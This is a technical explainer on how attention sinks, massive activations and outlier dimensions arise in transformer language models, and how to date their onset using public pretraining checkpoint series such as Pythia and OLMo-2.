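# When Attention Sinks, Massive Activations and Outlier Dimensions First Appear in Open Pretraining Checkpoints

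## What attention sinks, massive activations and outlier dimensions are

In a trained transformer, the type of neural network behind almost every large language model, a few internal values are far larger than the rest and occur in much the same places whatever text the model reads. Researchers describe them under three names. An attention sink is a token, usually the first in the text, that receives a large share of the model's attention whatever its content. A massive activation is a single internal value hundreds or thousands of times larger than the typical one. An outlier dimension is a coordinate of the model's internal vectors that is unusually large for most tokens. A newly initialised network has none of these, so each must appear during training, and outsiders can look for when it does by examining publicly released series of saved models.

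### The parts of a transformer

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. At each position it outputs a probability for every possible next token. An embedding table first turns each token into a vector of d numbers (5,120 in Pythia-12B, an open model). A stack of layers then adds to this vector, one layer after another. The running vector for each token is called the residual stream. Each of its d coordinates is a channel, which many papers call a dimension or a feature. An activation is the value of one channel at one token.

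Every layer consists of an attention block and an MLP block. In the pre-norm arrangement that most current models use, each block updates the residual stream h by the same rule:

h_new = h + F(Norm(h))

F is the block's own computation. Norm is a normalisation layer, which brings each token's vector to a standard size before the block receives it. The common RMSNorm version divides the vector by its root-mean-square, the square root of the average squared channel value; the older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) point out in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* that blocks depend on the direction of a token's vector far more than on its length, because their inputs are normalised. As a result, one value can grow very large without much changing what the next block computes. Because the stream is a sum, a large value that one block adds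 stays there until another block cancels it.

The attention block moves information between tokens. It contains several heads, and each head computes a query, a key and a value vector for every token. The score s(i, j) between token i and an earlier token j is the dot product of i's query with j's key, divided by the square root of the head's size. The softmax function then turns scores into weights:

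a(i, j) = exp(s(i, j)) / [exp(s(i, 1)) + … + exp(s(i, i))]

The sum stops at i because a causal mask hides later tokens. All weights are positive, and each token's weights add up to one. The head's output for token i is the weighted average of the value vectors. The MLP (feed-forward) block works on each token separately. It expands the token's vector, applies a nonlinear function and projects the result back to d channels.

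Each training step updates the weights of all these blocks once, using a batch of text. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) used batches of about a million tokens to train the small models in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved after a given step.

### A large attention weight

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, found attention sinks while trying to run language models on endless text. A model caches the keys and values of past tokens. Keeping only the most recent ones saves memory, but it made Llama-2-13B much worse at predicting text. The model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 5,158 when the cache held only the latest 1,024 tokens, compared with 5.40 when it held the first four tokens and the latest 1,020.

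To test whether those four tokens mattered for their content, the team replaced them with line breaks. Perplexity was 5.60, almost as good as with the original tokens, which suggests that their position matters rather than their meaning. Average attention scores in Llama-2-7B over 256 short sentences were consistent with this. Heads in the bottom two layers favoured recent tokens, while heads in every layer above concentrated on the first token.

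Xiao and colleagues attributed attention sinks to the softmax. Its weights add up to one, so a head must place its attention somewhere even when no token is relevant. The first token is the natural place because, under the causal mask, it is the only token visible from every position. Gu and colleagues later found some experimental support for this explanation, as models of up to a billion parameters developed no sinks when their attention lacked this normalisation. They also found that the first token's value vectors are unusually small in LLaMA3-8B, so a head can give it most of the weight while copying little from it. How much attention makes a sink is a matter of convention, so the sink rate is defined as the share of heads above a chosen threshold.

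### A large value at one token

Values in the residual stream have no fixed upper limit, unlike attention weights, which the softmax keeps from exceeding one. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen et al., 2024) measured hidden states, meaning all the residual-stream values at one layer. In LLaMA2-7B, the hidden state for a short sentence had about 40,000 activations, with a median magnitude of 0.2. The four largest were 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477. They were all in two channels, 1415 and 2533, and at two tokens, the first token and the first full stop or line break.

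The team proposed calling an activation massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least or around 1,000 times the median magnitude of its hidden state. They call this definition loose, and it leaves some cases unclear. In LLaMA2-7B, they count only four massive activations, although the fifth-largest activation has a magnitude of 157, nearly 800 times the median.

Other models show the same pattern, but the channels and tokens vary. In LLaMA2-13B, the massive activations occur in channels 2100 and 4743 and only at the first token. In Mixtral-8x7B, they also occur at delimiters and at words such as "and" and "of".

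The values of massive activations hardly depend on the input. Across 100 sequences, the largest one in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141. Setting the massive activations to zero at the layer where they first appear cut mean accuracy on five tasks from 68.95% to 36.75%, while setting them to their average values left it at 68.94%. Sun, Chen and colleagues conclude that they act as constants, like the fixed bias term in a linear equation.

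The thresholds come from finished models with billions of parameters, which limits their use for dating a first appearance. McClendon and colleagues note that smaller models show the same pattern at lower values, so they drop the absolute threshold and track the largest channel at the sink token instead. The same problem arises early in training, when a value may already be far larger than its neighbours but still below 100.

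### A large channel at many tokens

Work on outlier dimensions is older, and its definitions vary more. *BERT Busters* (Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues, 2021) examined first the weights and then the activations of BERT, an early transformer that fills in missing words. It defined an outlier dimension as one whose two LayerNorm parameters were both at least three standard deviations from the mean in at least half the layers. BERT-base had two, dimensions 308 and 381, and up to 95% of input tokens had abnormally high magnitudes in the outlier dimensions.

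Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *LLM.int8()*, counted a feature as an outlier if its activations had a magnitude of at least 6 in at least 25% of layers and at 6% or more of token positions. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, looked only at the last layer. They ranked all absolute activations there over 50,000 text fragments and kept the dimensions whose median fell in the top 1%. Pythia-12B had 36 such dimensions and OLMo2-13B had 24.

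The table below uses invented numbers to show why a channel can have a massive activation without being an outlier dimension, and vice versa. Each row is a token, and each column is a channel of the residual stream at one layer.

| Token | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 | Channel 4 | Channel 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.2 | **2,400** | −0.1 | **8.1** | 0.3 |
| river | −0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | **7.6** | −0.1 |
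| was | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.3 | **8.4** | 0.2 |
| very | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.4 | **7.9** | −0.2 |
| cold | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | **8.8** | 0.1 |

The median magnitude in the table is 0.2. Channel 2 has a massive activation at the first token, 12,000 times the median, and ordinary values everywhere else. Channel 4 is large at every token, but it peaks at 44 times the median and its magnitude never comes near 100. The mean magnitude is about 480 for channel 2 and about 8 for channel 4, so ranking channels by mean would wrongly put channel 2 first. Ranking them by median, 0.3 for channel 2 and 8.1 for channel 4, gives the correct order. In a real sequence of 4,096 tokens, the first token makes up 0.02% of positions, far below the 6% in Dettmers and colleagues' rule.

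Attention sinks appear in a different table from this one. Each attention head has its own token-by-token grid of weights, and a sink shows up there as a column of large weights under the sink token.

In real models, outlier dimensions and massive activations can occur separately. Sun, Chen and colleagues applied Dettmers's definition of an outlier feature, adding the condition that a feature qualify in more than 90 of 100 sequences. They found 10 outlier features in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, none of which was a channel with massive activations. In an image model, MAE ViT-L, they found no massive activations, although channel 927 is uniformly large across all tokens.

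The distinction between massive activations and outlier dimensions depends on defining outliers by activations. Channel 2100 of LLaMA2-13B, which carries a massive activation, also has an outlier weight in its LayerNorm, so a criterion based on weights, such as the one in *BERT Busters*, could make the two categories overlap.

Terminology varies across papers. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) classifies massive activations as one subtype of "activation outliers", while *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) calls outliers tied to a dimension "residual sinks" and those tied to a token "attention sinks".

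### Onset layer and onset step

The word "emerge" causes more confusion than any of these labels, because papers use it for both depth in the network and time in training. Sun, Chen and colleagues use it for depth. In LLaMA2-7B, the massive activations are absent after layer 1, present after layer 2, and nearly constant from then until layer 30 of 32. In LLaMA2-13B, they appear at layer 4. A single layer's computation produces them, with no gradual build-up. The onset layer is the layer at which the phenomenon first appears within one checkpoint.

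Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced the jump to one or two early "step-up" blocks, mainly MLP blocks, which write the extreme values into the stream. Near the end, "step-down" blocks cancel these values by writing similar ones with the opposite sign. They count attention and MLP blocks separately, so their block 4 in Llama 2 7B is the MLP of layer 2, which matches the earlier paper. It is also consistent with the attention maps of Xiao and colleagues, where the sink begins in the third layer, the first to read the stream after the massive activations enter it. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also describes an abrupt appearance within one layer.

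All of this describes finished models, so it doesn't show when in training the pattern arose. Answering that requires the onset step, which is the training step at which a statistic first passes a stated criterion and stays past it. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) points out that Xiao and colleagues did not study how sinks form during pretraining. Gu and colleagues did study this, and in a model of about 60 million parameters they saw the sink appear between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of 20,000.

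Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) use both meanings in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, writing that massive activations emerge in early layers and that they emerge late in training. These claims are consistent because a phenomenon can have an early onset layer and a late onset step. The architecture does not necessarily determine the onset layer, since McClendon and colleagues found that it varied when they changed only the random seed.

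Dettmers and colleagues use "emergence" in another sense, to describe changes across model sizes. In their comparison of separately trained models, outlier features spread gradually as size increased and reached every layer at around 6.7 billion parameters. The comparison does not measure when the features formed within any one training run.

### Why the onset matters

Engineers care about large values because they make low-precision arithmetic less accurate. Such arithmetic stores numbers in 8 or even 4 bits to save memory and time. The simplest 8-bit scheme divides all values in a block by the largest magnitude and maps the results onto whole numbers from −127 to 127. For the LLaMA2-7B hidden state above, whose maximum is 2,622, neighbouring levels would be about 20.6 apart. Every value smaller than roughly 10.3 in magnitude would round to zero, leaving only about the hundred largest activations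 nonzero.

A separate scale for each token confines that damage to the tokens with massive activations, but it does not help with outlier dimensions, which put a large value in every token's vector. Dettmers and colleagues faced this problem. In a model with 13 billion parameters, perplexity rose from 12.45 at full precision to 16.48 with separate scales for rows and columns. It returned to 12.45 when they kept the outlier dimensions, about 0.1% of the total, in 16 bits.

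The timing of outliers matters for low-precision training because they form during training itself. *A Comprehensive FP8 Training Recipe for Reasoning-Enhanced Language Models* (2025) calls strong activation outliers a key obstacle to 8-bit training, and *The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training* (2026) calls extreme outliers the central challenge at 4 bits. According to *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026), outliers start as spikes that drift between channels and later settle into persistent "hot channels". Knowing when they settle is useful because a training system can then protect a fixed list of channels instead of searching for them at every step.

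Outlier dimensions also matter to researchers who study what models represent, because they can distort cosine similarity, the standard measure of how alike two vectors are. The measure is a sum over channels, so one channel with very large values can dominate it. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) found that one to five dimensions dominated the measure in the later layers of all four transformers it tested. In two layers of XLNet, a single dimension supplied more than 99% of the expected similarity between random tokens. However, the dimensions that dominated similarity were not the ones that mattered most to the models' predictions.

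A massive activation can similarly distort measures taken over a whole sequence. Fahradyan and colleagues summarise earlier work in which one token's very large norm creates a dominant singular value and lowers matrix entropy, a measure of how many directions the representations use. If similarity jumps or entropy falls between checkpoints, the cause may therefore be the growth of one channel or one token, with very little change in the rest of the representation.

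## Open checkpoint series and how to date a first appearance

Dating a first appearance requires checkpoints from before and after the change, so any date depends first on which checkpoints the developers saved. A few groups have released intermediate checkpoints along with the final weights. Their schedules differ most in the first few billion tokens, when the change seems likely to occur. Gu and colleagues' small model had been trained on between one and two billion tokens when its attention sink appeared.

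### The public series

*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) released models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, each trained once on the Pile, a large collection of English text, and once on a deduplicated copy. Every model has 154 checkpoints: step 0 (the untrained network), the powers of two from 1 to 512, and every 1,000th step up to 143,000. All sizes trained on the same version of the Pile read the data in the same order, so an event triggered by a particular batch of text should appear at the same step in each of them.

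The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training*, a checkpoint series for studying the start of training in its smallest OLMo-2 model. Ai2 made the series after the original run by restarting from the same untrained weights and saving every 1,000 steps. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, used 37 of these checkpoints, from step 0 to step 36,000. The re-run is not identical to the original because training on this hardware is not deterministic. A researcher can check how far the two diverge at steps 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000, where both repositories have checkpoints.

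That short list of shared steps is a little surprising, because Ai2's *OLMo* code repository describes checkpoints as available at least every 1,000 steps for all OLMo-2 sizes. It helps to list the saved versions before planning a study, and Ai2's *OLMo 2 0425 1B* model card includes a few lines of code for this.

OLMo-2 7B has some checkpoints before step 1,000, at irregular intervals. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) used 32 of the model's checkpoints to study how the output layer develops. The first six were at steps 150, 600, 700, 850, 900 and 1,000, and their list does not include step 0. They decided against OLMo-3 because it has no checkpoints between step 0 and step 1,000.

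*Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Pythia models' preference for correct word forms began to rise before 100 million tokens, roughly step 48. OLMo-3 has no checkpoint early enough to show whether its preference rises as early.

Other series start later still. Apertus-8B, a multilingual model, reportedly has its first public checkpoint at about 210 billion tokens. He et al. also ruled out TinyLlama, whose first intermediate checkpoint comes at 10 billion tokens, and SmolLM3, which has one roughly every 94 billion tokens.

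### Converting steps to tokens

Step numbers from different series are not comparable, because one step covers a different amount of text in each. The conversion is

tokens = steps × sequences per batch × tokens per sequence

Pythia uses batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens at every model size. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) reports batches of 1,024 sequences of 4,096 tokens for OLMo-2 7B. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports 512 sequences of 8,192 tokens for its 7B model, which is the same number of tokens per batch as OLMo-2 7B.

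| Series | Tokens per step | First checkpoint after step 0 | Checkpoints between 1 and 4.2 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, all sizes | 2,097,152 | Step 1 (2.1 million) | 1.07, 2.10 and 4.19 billion |
| OLMo-2 1B early training | 2,097,152 | Step 1,000 (2.10 billion) | 2.10 and 4.19 billion |
| OLMo-2 7B, as He and colleagues used it | 4,194,304 | Step 150 (0.63 billion) | 2.52, 2.94, 3.57, 3.77 and 4.19 billion |
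| OLMo-3 7B | 4,194,304 | Step 1,000 (4.19 billion) | 4.19 billion |
| Apertus-8B | – | About 210 billion | None |

We can check the batch sizes by comparing the token count the formula gives at each run's final step with the published count. For Pythia, 143,000 steps give 299.9 billion tokens, the total that Biderman and colleagues report. For OLMo-2 1B, step 1,907,359 gives 4,000 billion, and Ai2 labels that checkpoint 4,001 billion. For OLMo-2 7B, step 928,646 gives 3,895 billion, and the label is 3,896 billion. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) lists an earlier 7B checkpoint, step 19,000, at 80 billion tokens, and the formula gives 79.7 billion.

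The check also reveals errors. Reblitz-Richardson puts step 1,413,814 of OLMo-3 7B at about 10 trillion tokens, but at 4.19 million tokens per step, the count is 5.93 trillion, which matches the total in *Olmo 3*.

Pythia is the best general choice for dating an onset between 1 and 4 billion tokens. It has a checkpoint close to each end of that range, one in the middle and ten below it. OLMo-2 7B has more closely spaced checkpoints from 2.5 billion tokens onwards but a wide gap before that. OLMo-2 1B can show only whether the change came before 2.1 billion tokens, between 2.1 and 4.2 billion, or later. In OLMo-3, a change in this range appears only as a difference between the untrained network and the first trained checkpoint. Apertus is useful for confirming that a phenomenon is present and following its later course, but not for dating an early onset.

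Two runs can be at different stages of training after the same number of tokens. Most runs begin with a warmup, during which the learning rate, which scales each weight update, rises from near zero to its peak. Pythia's warmup ends at step 1,430, or 3.0 billion tokens. OLMo-2 7B warms up over 2,000 steps, or 8.4 billion tokens, so after 3.0 billion it has reached about a third of its peak learning rate. The date of a first appearance is more useful if it includes the step, the token count and when warmup ends.

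### What the gap between two checkpoints hides

Suppose a model's sink rate is near zero at step 512 of a Pythia run and high at step 1,000. The rise happened somewhere in the 488 updates between them, while the model trained on about a billion tokens, and the released weights cannot narrow this down. Plots usually join the two points with a straight line, which makes the rise look gradual even if it took only twenty steps.

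Suppose that the max-to-median ratio jumps between the same two checkpoints. The sink could have formed hundreds of steps before or after the massive activation, and the saved weights would look the same. If a paper reports on this basis that the two arise together, its evidence shows only that they arise within 488 steps of each other.

Two events can be put in order only if they fall in different gaps between checkpoints. If the ratio first passes its criterion at the step 512 checkpoint and the sink rate at the step 1,000 checkpoint, the ratio came first. The lag could be anywhere from 1 to 743 steps, because the ratio could have passed at any step from 257 to 512 and the sink rate at any step from 513 to 1,000.

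A gap between checkpoints can also hide something temporary. If an outlier grows in one channel, fades and reappears in another, as the account of drifting spikes in low-precision training describes, the checkpoints may catch only the last stage. Missing checkpoints had a clear effect in a study by He and colleagues, although it concerned the output layer. They tracked directions in the output weights of Pythia-1B and found that 24% peaked early and then decayed when they started from step 0, but only 0.02% did when they left out everything before step 256.

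More runs with the same schedule do not narrow the gap between checkpoints, but they can help show which change comes first. If the ratio passes its threshold by step 512 in some runs while the sink rate does not, and the reverse never happens, that is evidence that the ratio tends to pass first.

The direct remedy is to train through the gap again and save checkpoints more often, which takes little compute for small models. He and colleagues trained four 31-million-parameter models on the first 10 billion tokens of Pythia's data, in Pythia's order, and each took about 21 hours on a single GPU. At that speed, the first 2.1 billion tokens would take less than five hours, and a researcher could save every ten steps. A new run at 7 or 12 billion parameters would need much more compute, and like Ai2's re-run, it may not reproduce the original exactly.

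### Four definitions of the onset step

Even with a checkpoint at every step, researchers would still have to decide which point on a rising curve to call the onset. Four definitions are common choices:

- **Fixed threshold:** the first checkpoint at which the statistic passes a chosen value and stays past it.
- **Fraction of the final value:** the same rule, with the threshold set at, for example, half of what the statistic reaches at the end of training.
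- **Steepest rise:** the gap in which the statistic grows fastest per step.
- **Fitted change point:** the place where a flat line followed by a rising line bends, when fitted to the curve.

The invented series below shows how far they can differ. It gives one layer's max-to-median ratio at some of Pythia's checkpoints. The ratio is 5 from step 0 through step 256.

| Step | 256 | 512 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 | 6,000 | 16,000 | 143,000 |
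|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio | 5 | 8 | 31 | 125 | 281 | 500 | 640 | 740 | 1,000 | 1,200 |

With a fixed threshold of 100, the onset lies between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The ratio passes 600, half of its final value, between steps 4,000 and 5,000. It rises most steeply between steps 3,000 and 4,000, where it increases by 219.

The change-point fit uses the logarithms of the step and the ratio, up to step 4,000. Between steps 1,000 and 4,000, the ratio quadruples each time the step number doubles, which gives a straight line on logarithmic axes. Along that line, the ratio falls a hundredfold when the step number falls tenfold, so it goes from 500 at step 4,000 to its baseline of 5 at step 400, which is the change point.

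| Definition | Onset step | Tokens at Pythia's batch size |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted change point | 400 | 0.8 billion |
| Fixed threshold of 100 | 1,000 to 2,000 | 2.1 to 4.2 billion |
| Steepest rise | 3,000 to 4,000 | 6.3 to 8.4 billion |
| Half of the final value | 4,000 to 5,000 | 8.4 to 10.5 billion |

The earliest and latest dates differ by a factor of at least ten for the same model. Each definition also has a setting that can move its date. Raising the fixed threshold to 1,000, the ratio in Sun, Chen and colleagues' definition of a massive activation, moves the onset to step 16,000. Measuring the steepest rise on the logarithm of the ratio makes that date earlier, between steps 512 and 1,000, where the ratio grows almost fourfold. The half-value date would be later if training had continued and the ratio had kept growing, and nobody can calculate it until the run has finished.

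The change point at step 400 is an estimate that assumes the curve has a particular shape, though it looks the most precise because it is a single step. There is no checkpoint at step 400, and the data show only that the ratio was 5 at step 256 and 8 at step 512.

These differences matter most when comparing two phenomena. The sink rate cannot exceed 1, while the max-to-median ratio has no fixed ceiling, so no threshold means the same thing for both. The choice of thresholds could therefore determine which phenomenon appears first. Dating each one by when it reaches a set fraction of its final value puts both on a common scale, but gives a late date to a statistic that rises early and then keeps rising slowly for the rest of training. A claim that one phenomenon precedes the other is much more convincing if it holds under at least two definitions of first appearance.

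A threshold set relative to the untrained network is probably the best default, because it doesn't require knowing how the run ends. He et al. used such a rule to date when word categories became recoverable from the output weights. Accuracy had to be at least 0.55, and at least 0.05 above its step-0 value, for three successive checkpoints. Requiring three checkpoints guards against brief fluctuations, but how strict this is depends on their spacing. Three successive Pythia checkpoints span 24 steps if the first is at step 8, but nearly 1,500 if it is at step 512.

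Such fluctuations can be large. Reblitz-Richardson trained simple classifiers on the hidden states of the OLMo-2 1B early-training checkpoints to find when moral meaning that depends on several words became detectable. The average over four random seeds gave an onset at step 5,000, but individual seeds ranged from 4,000 to 7,000, although all used the same checkpoints.

Some methods also work only after a certain amount of training. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for directions in OLMo-3 7B that correspond to traits such as sycophancy, and found that they appear within the first 0.22% of pretraining, or about 13 billion tokens. They call this date conservative because their method needs the model to write coherent text. Attention weights and activation sizes can be measured from the start of training, since even an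 untrained network produces both.

### A measurement protocol

The inputs should be the same token sequences at every checkpoint. Adding text can't lower the maximum but may raise it, so a sample that grows halfway through a study can create an apparent rise. The same token sequences can't be used for both Pythia and OLMo-2, because OLMo-2's vocabulary is about twice the size and splits text differently. The nearest equivalent across suites is to use the same documents, cut to the same number of tokens.

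Sequence length also affects attention measurements, because an untrained model could appear to have sinks on very short prompts. Attention in an untrained network is roughly uniform, so token i gives the first token a weight of about 1/i. Averaged over a sequence of 8 tokens, this weight is 0.34, above the common sink threshold of 0.3. The average falls to 0.07 over 64 tokens and 0.007 over 1,024.

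Some tokenisers put a special beginning-of-sequence token before the text, and a study should state whether its inputs included one. Pythia uses the same token to mark the beginning and the end of a text. During training, documents were packed together into fixed-length sequences, so the first position would often have held an ordinary token from the middle of a document. Measuring with and without the special token would show whether the result depends on it.

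Filtering needs the same care. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B on the same 96 long documents throughout training, which is sound practice. It also discards the first few tokens of each document and any others with unusually large vectors. This filtering suits a study of how documents differ, but it removes the sink tokens, so the paper's curves cannot date sinks or massive activations.

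A study should measure every layer, because the onset layer is not known in advance and may move during training. If massive activations first form at layer 6 and later at layer 4, a study that records only layer 4 will report the date of the move as the onset. Absolute thresholds are also risky because activation scale varies by layer and over training. Reblitz-Richardson found that the typical activation in OLMo-2 1B is about eight times larger in late layers than in early ones, and Moskvoretskii and colleagues report that the scale of the residual stream varies substantially over pretraining. Dividing each activation by a typical value from the same layer and checkpoint accounts for both kinds of variation.

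The step-0 checkpoint gives the baseline for all of these statistics. He and colleagues' list does not include one for OLMo-2 7B, but a researcher could generate a substitute. Walsh and colleagues state that the model's initial weights came from a truncated normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.02. Drawing new weights from that distribution would give a comparable untrained network, though not the exact weights Ai2 started from.

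One training run cannot show how much an onset varies by chance. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) adds 45 Pythia runs, nine for each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. With the original runs included, each size has ten seeds with 154 checkpoints each. The seed sets both the initial weights and the composition of the batches, so either could cause a difference between runs. Seeds may also differ in which channels carry the large values, so a comparison should not follow one channel number across runs.

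Two of the 410M runs, seeds 3 and 4, had sudden spikes in training loss and ended with unusual accuracy, so it would be sensible to report them separately. The collection stops at 410 million parameters. For larger sizes, the closest public substitute is the model trained on the deduplicated Pile, which is a second run with different data. For another architecture, van der Wal and colleagues point to an earlier release of ten GPT-2 runs, at 124 and 355 million parameters, with 600 intermediate checkpoints each.

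### Architecture differences between the suites

Pythia computes its attention and MLP blocks in parallel from the same residual stream:

h_new = h + Attention(Norm(h)) + MLP(Norm(h))

In most other models, each layer's MLP runs after the attention block and receives its output, whereas in Pythia that output first reaches an MLP in the next layer. This difference alone could make the onset layer one higher in Pythia for a process that needs an attention block followed by an MLP.

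OLMo-2 differs in a way that affects the size of activations directly. It normalises the output of each block instead of its input:

h_new = h + Norm(F(h))

RMSNorm divides by the root-mean-square, then multiplies each channel by a learned gain. Before the gain, no channel can exceed the square root of d, which is 64 for OLMo-2 7B with its 4,096 channels. Sun, Chen and colleagues found a value of 2,622 in LLaMA2-7B. A single OLMo-2 block would need a gain of at least 41 in the relevant channel to write a value that large, or several blocks would have to build it up together. A fixed threshold of 100 is therefore harder for OLMo-2 to reach than for Pythia, and a late date under that threshold could reflect the normalisation alone.

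OLMo-2 also normalises queries and keys before computing attention scores, as does OLMo-3. Walsh and colleagues adopted this to stop the scores from growing so large that training fails. An attention sink requires a large difference in scores. For one token to receive 0.3 of the weight against 1,000 others with equal scores, its score must be about 6 higher than theirs. Query-key normalisation limits that difference unless the learned gains grow. It may therefore delay or weaken sinks, but we can't tell from the formula alone whether it does.

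Definitions based on weights transfer even less well. The criterion in *BERT Busters* requires both LayerNorm parameters, a gain and a bias, to be unusual. OLMo-2's RMSNorm has no bias, and the first OLMo models used a LayerNorm with no learned parameters.

He and colleagues do not treat OLMo-2 as another point on Pythia's size scale because the two differ in architecture, tokeniser, data, optimiser and learning-rate schedule. If the two suites give different onset steps, any of these differences could be responsible. Agreement would be more informative because it would occur despite all five differences.

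## Attention sinks: the sink rate and when it rises

Gu and colleagues' sink rate is the closest thing to a standard measure of attention sinks, and several later papers adapt it. Their paper also includes many controlled training runs to test what makes sinks appear sooner, later or not at all.

### From attention weights to a sink rate

The measure starts with a single head. Gu and colleagues define the importance score of position k as the average weight that token k receives from every token able to see it, including itself:

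α(k) = [a(k, k) + a(k+1, k) + … + a(T, k)] / (T − k + 1)

T is the number of tokens in the sequence, and a(i, k) is the attention weight from token i to token k. The grid below shows invented attention weights for one head on a four-token sequence.

| Attention from | to token 1 | to token 2 | to token 3 | to token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 1.0 | | | |
| Token 2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | | |
| Token 3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | |
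| Token 4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The score of the first token is the mean of its column, 0.70. The second token's score is the mean of three entries, 0.20.

A head counts as having a sink on the first token if its α(1) is above 0.3. The sink rate of a layer is the share of its heads that have a sink, and the sink rate of the model is the average over its layers. Gu and colleagues say there is no principled way to choose the threshold. They chose 0.3 because it is strict but less sensitive to sequence length than higher values.

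A whole-model rate doesn't show where the sinks are. In a model with ten layers of eight heads, a rate of 20% could mean that every head in two layers has a sink, or that a few heads in each layer do. This matters for dating when sinks appear, because *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* found that middle layers acquire them first in three public models of about a billion parameters.

The sink rate can also depend on whether the threshold is applied before or after averaging. Suppose a head gives the first token an attention score of 0.4 on half of the test sequences and 0.1 on the other half. Applying the threshold to each sequence and then averaging gives that head a rate of 50%. Averaging the scores first gives 0.25, which is below the threshold, so the head does not count. Gu and colleagues use the first procedure, averaging the metric over 100 sequences.

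### What uniform attention would score

If a head spreads its attention evenly, as an untrained one roughly does, token i gives the first token a weight of 1/i. The score is then

α(1) = (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T) / T = H_T / T

where H_T is the T-th harmonic number. It grows only about as fast as the logarithm of T, so the baseline falls quickly as sequences get longer.

How strict a threshold of 0.3 is therefore depends on the sequence length. The last column of the table gives the score of a head whose pre-softmax attention score is always 3 higher for the first token than for any other token.

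| Tokens in the sequence | Uniform head | 0.3 as a multiple of uniform | Head that favours the first token by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.211 | 1.4 | 0.75 |
| 64 | 0.074 | 4.0 | 0.46 |
| 2,048 | 0.004 | 75 | 0.05 |

That last head has a sink at 64 tokens and none at 2,048, although the head itself is the same. Gu and colleagues find that the sink rate also falls with sequence length in real models, especially at stricter thresholds. They recommend fixing the length and use 64 tokens themselves. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics (2026)*, which adapts the rate to an architecture without conventional attention, uses only 16. For softmax attention, a length that short would put the uniform baseline uncomfortably close to the 0.3 threshold.

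Trained heads can have much stronger sinks than the head in the table. Xiao and colleagues found that, in sequences of 4,096 tokens, the last token often gave more than half of its attention to the first token in all but the bottom two layers. If the other 4,095 tokens all have the same score, the first token's score must be 8.3 higher to receive half of the attention.

The exact baseline depends on which attention weights a study includes. *How Does Attention Help? (2026)* derives a baseline of (1 + H_{T−1})/T, or 0.090 at 64 tokens, for uniform attention in which only the first token attends to itself, because it has no other token to attend to. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, leave out the first token's attention to itself, which is always 1, and this lowers the 64-token baseline to 0.059.

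Evenly spread attention over 160 tokens would give an average weight of 0.029, so a value near 0.5 is about 17 times that baseline. Rizwan and colleagues put the multiple at roughly eighty because they use a baseline of about 1/T, which is the weight from the last token only. Earlier tokens have fewer tokens to attend to, so their even weights are larger.

*Before Attention Sinks Form (2026)* avoids most of the problem by averaging only over tokens from position 16 onwards, counting from zero. Under uniform attention, each of these tokens would give the first token no more than 0.06 of its attention. This seems a sensible choice for early checkpoints, where attention is still close to uniform.

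### What the threshold hides

Suppose that all the heads in a layer strengthen their attention to the first token at the same pace.

| Checkpoint | Average attention to the first token | Sink rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0% |
| B | 0.29 | 0% |
| C | 0.31 | 100% |
| D | 0.90 | 100% |

Between A and B, the attention nearly triples, but the sink rate stays at zero. Between B and C, the attention rises by only 0.02, and the rate goes from zero to its maximum. The rate stays there from C to D, although the attention rises much more. A plot of the rate would therefore show a sudden jump between B and C, even though the heads had been changing since A.

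The sink rate can also climb smoothly when each head switches abruptly, if the heads switch at different steps. The shape of a sink-rate curve is therefore weak evidence of whether sinks form suddenly or gradually.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns (2026)* had the same problem with a different yes-or-no test, which first counted a head as a sink only if every token gave its highest weight to the first token. This missed heads that were still becoming sinks, because sinks emerge gradually. The paper switched to comparing two checkpoints and flagged any head in which every later position had increased its attention to the first token.

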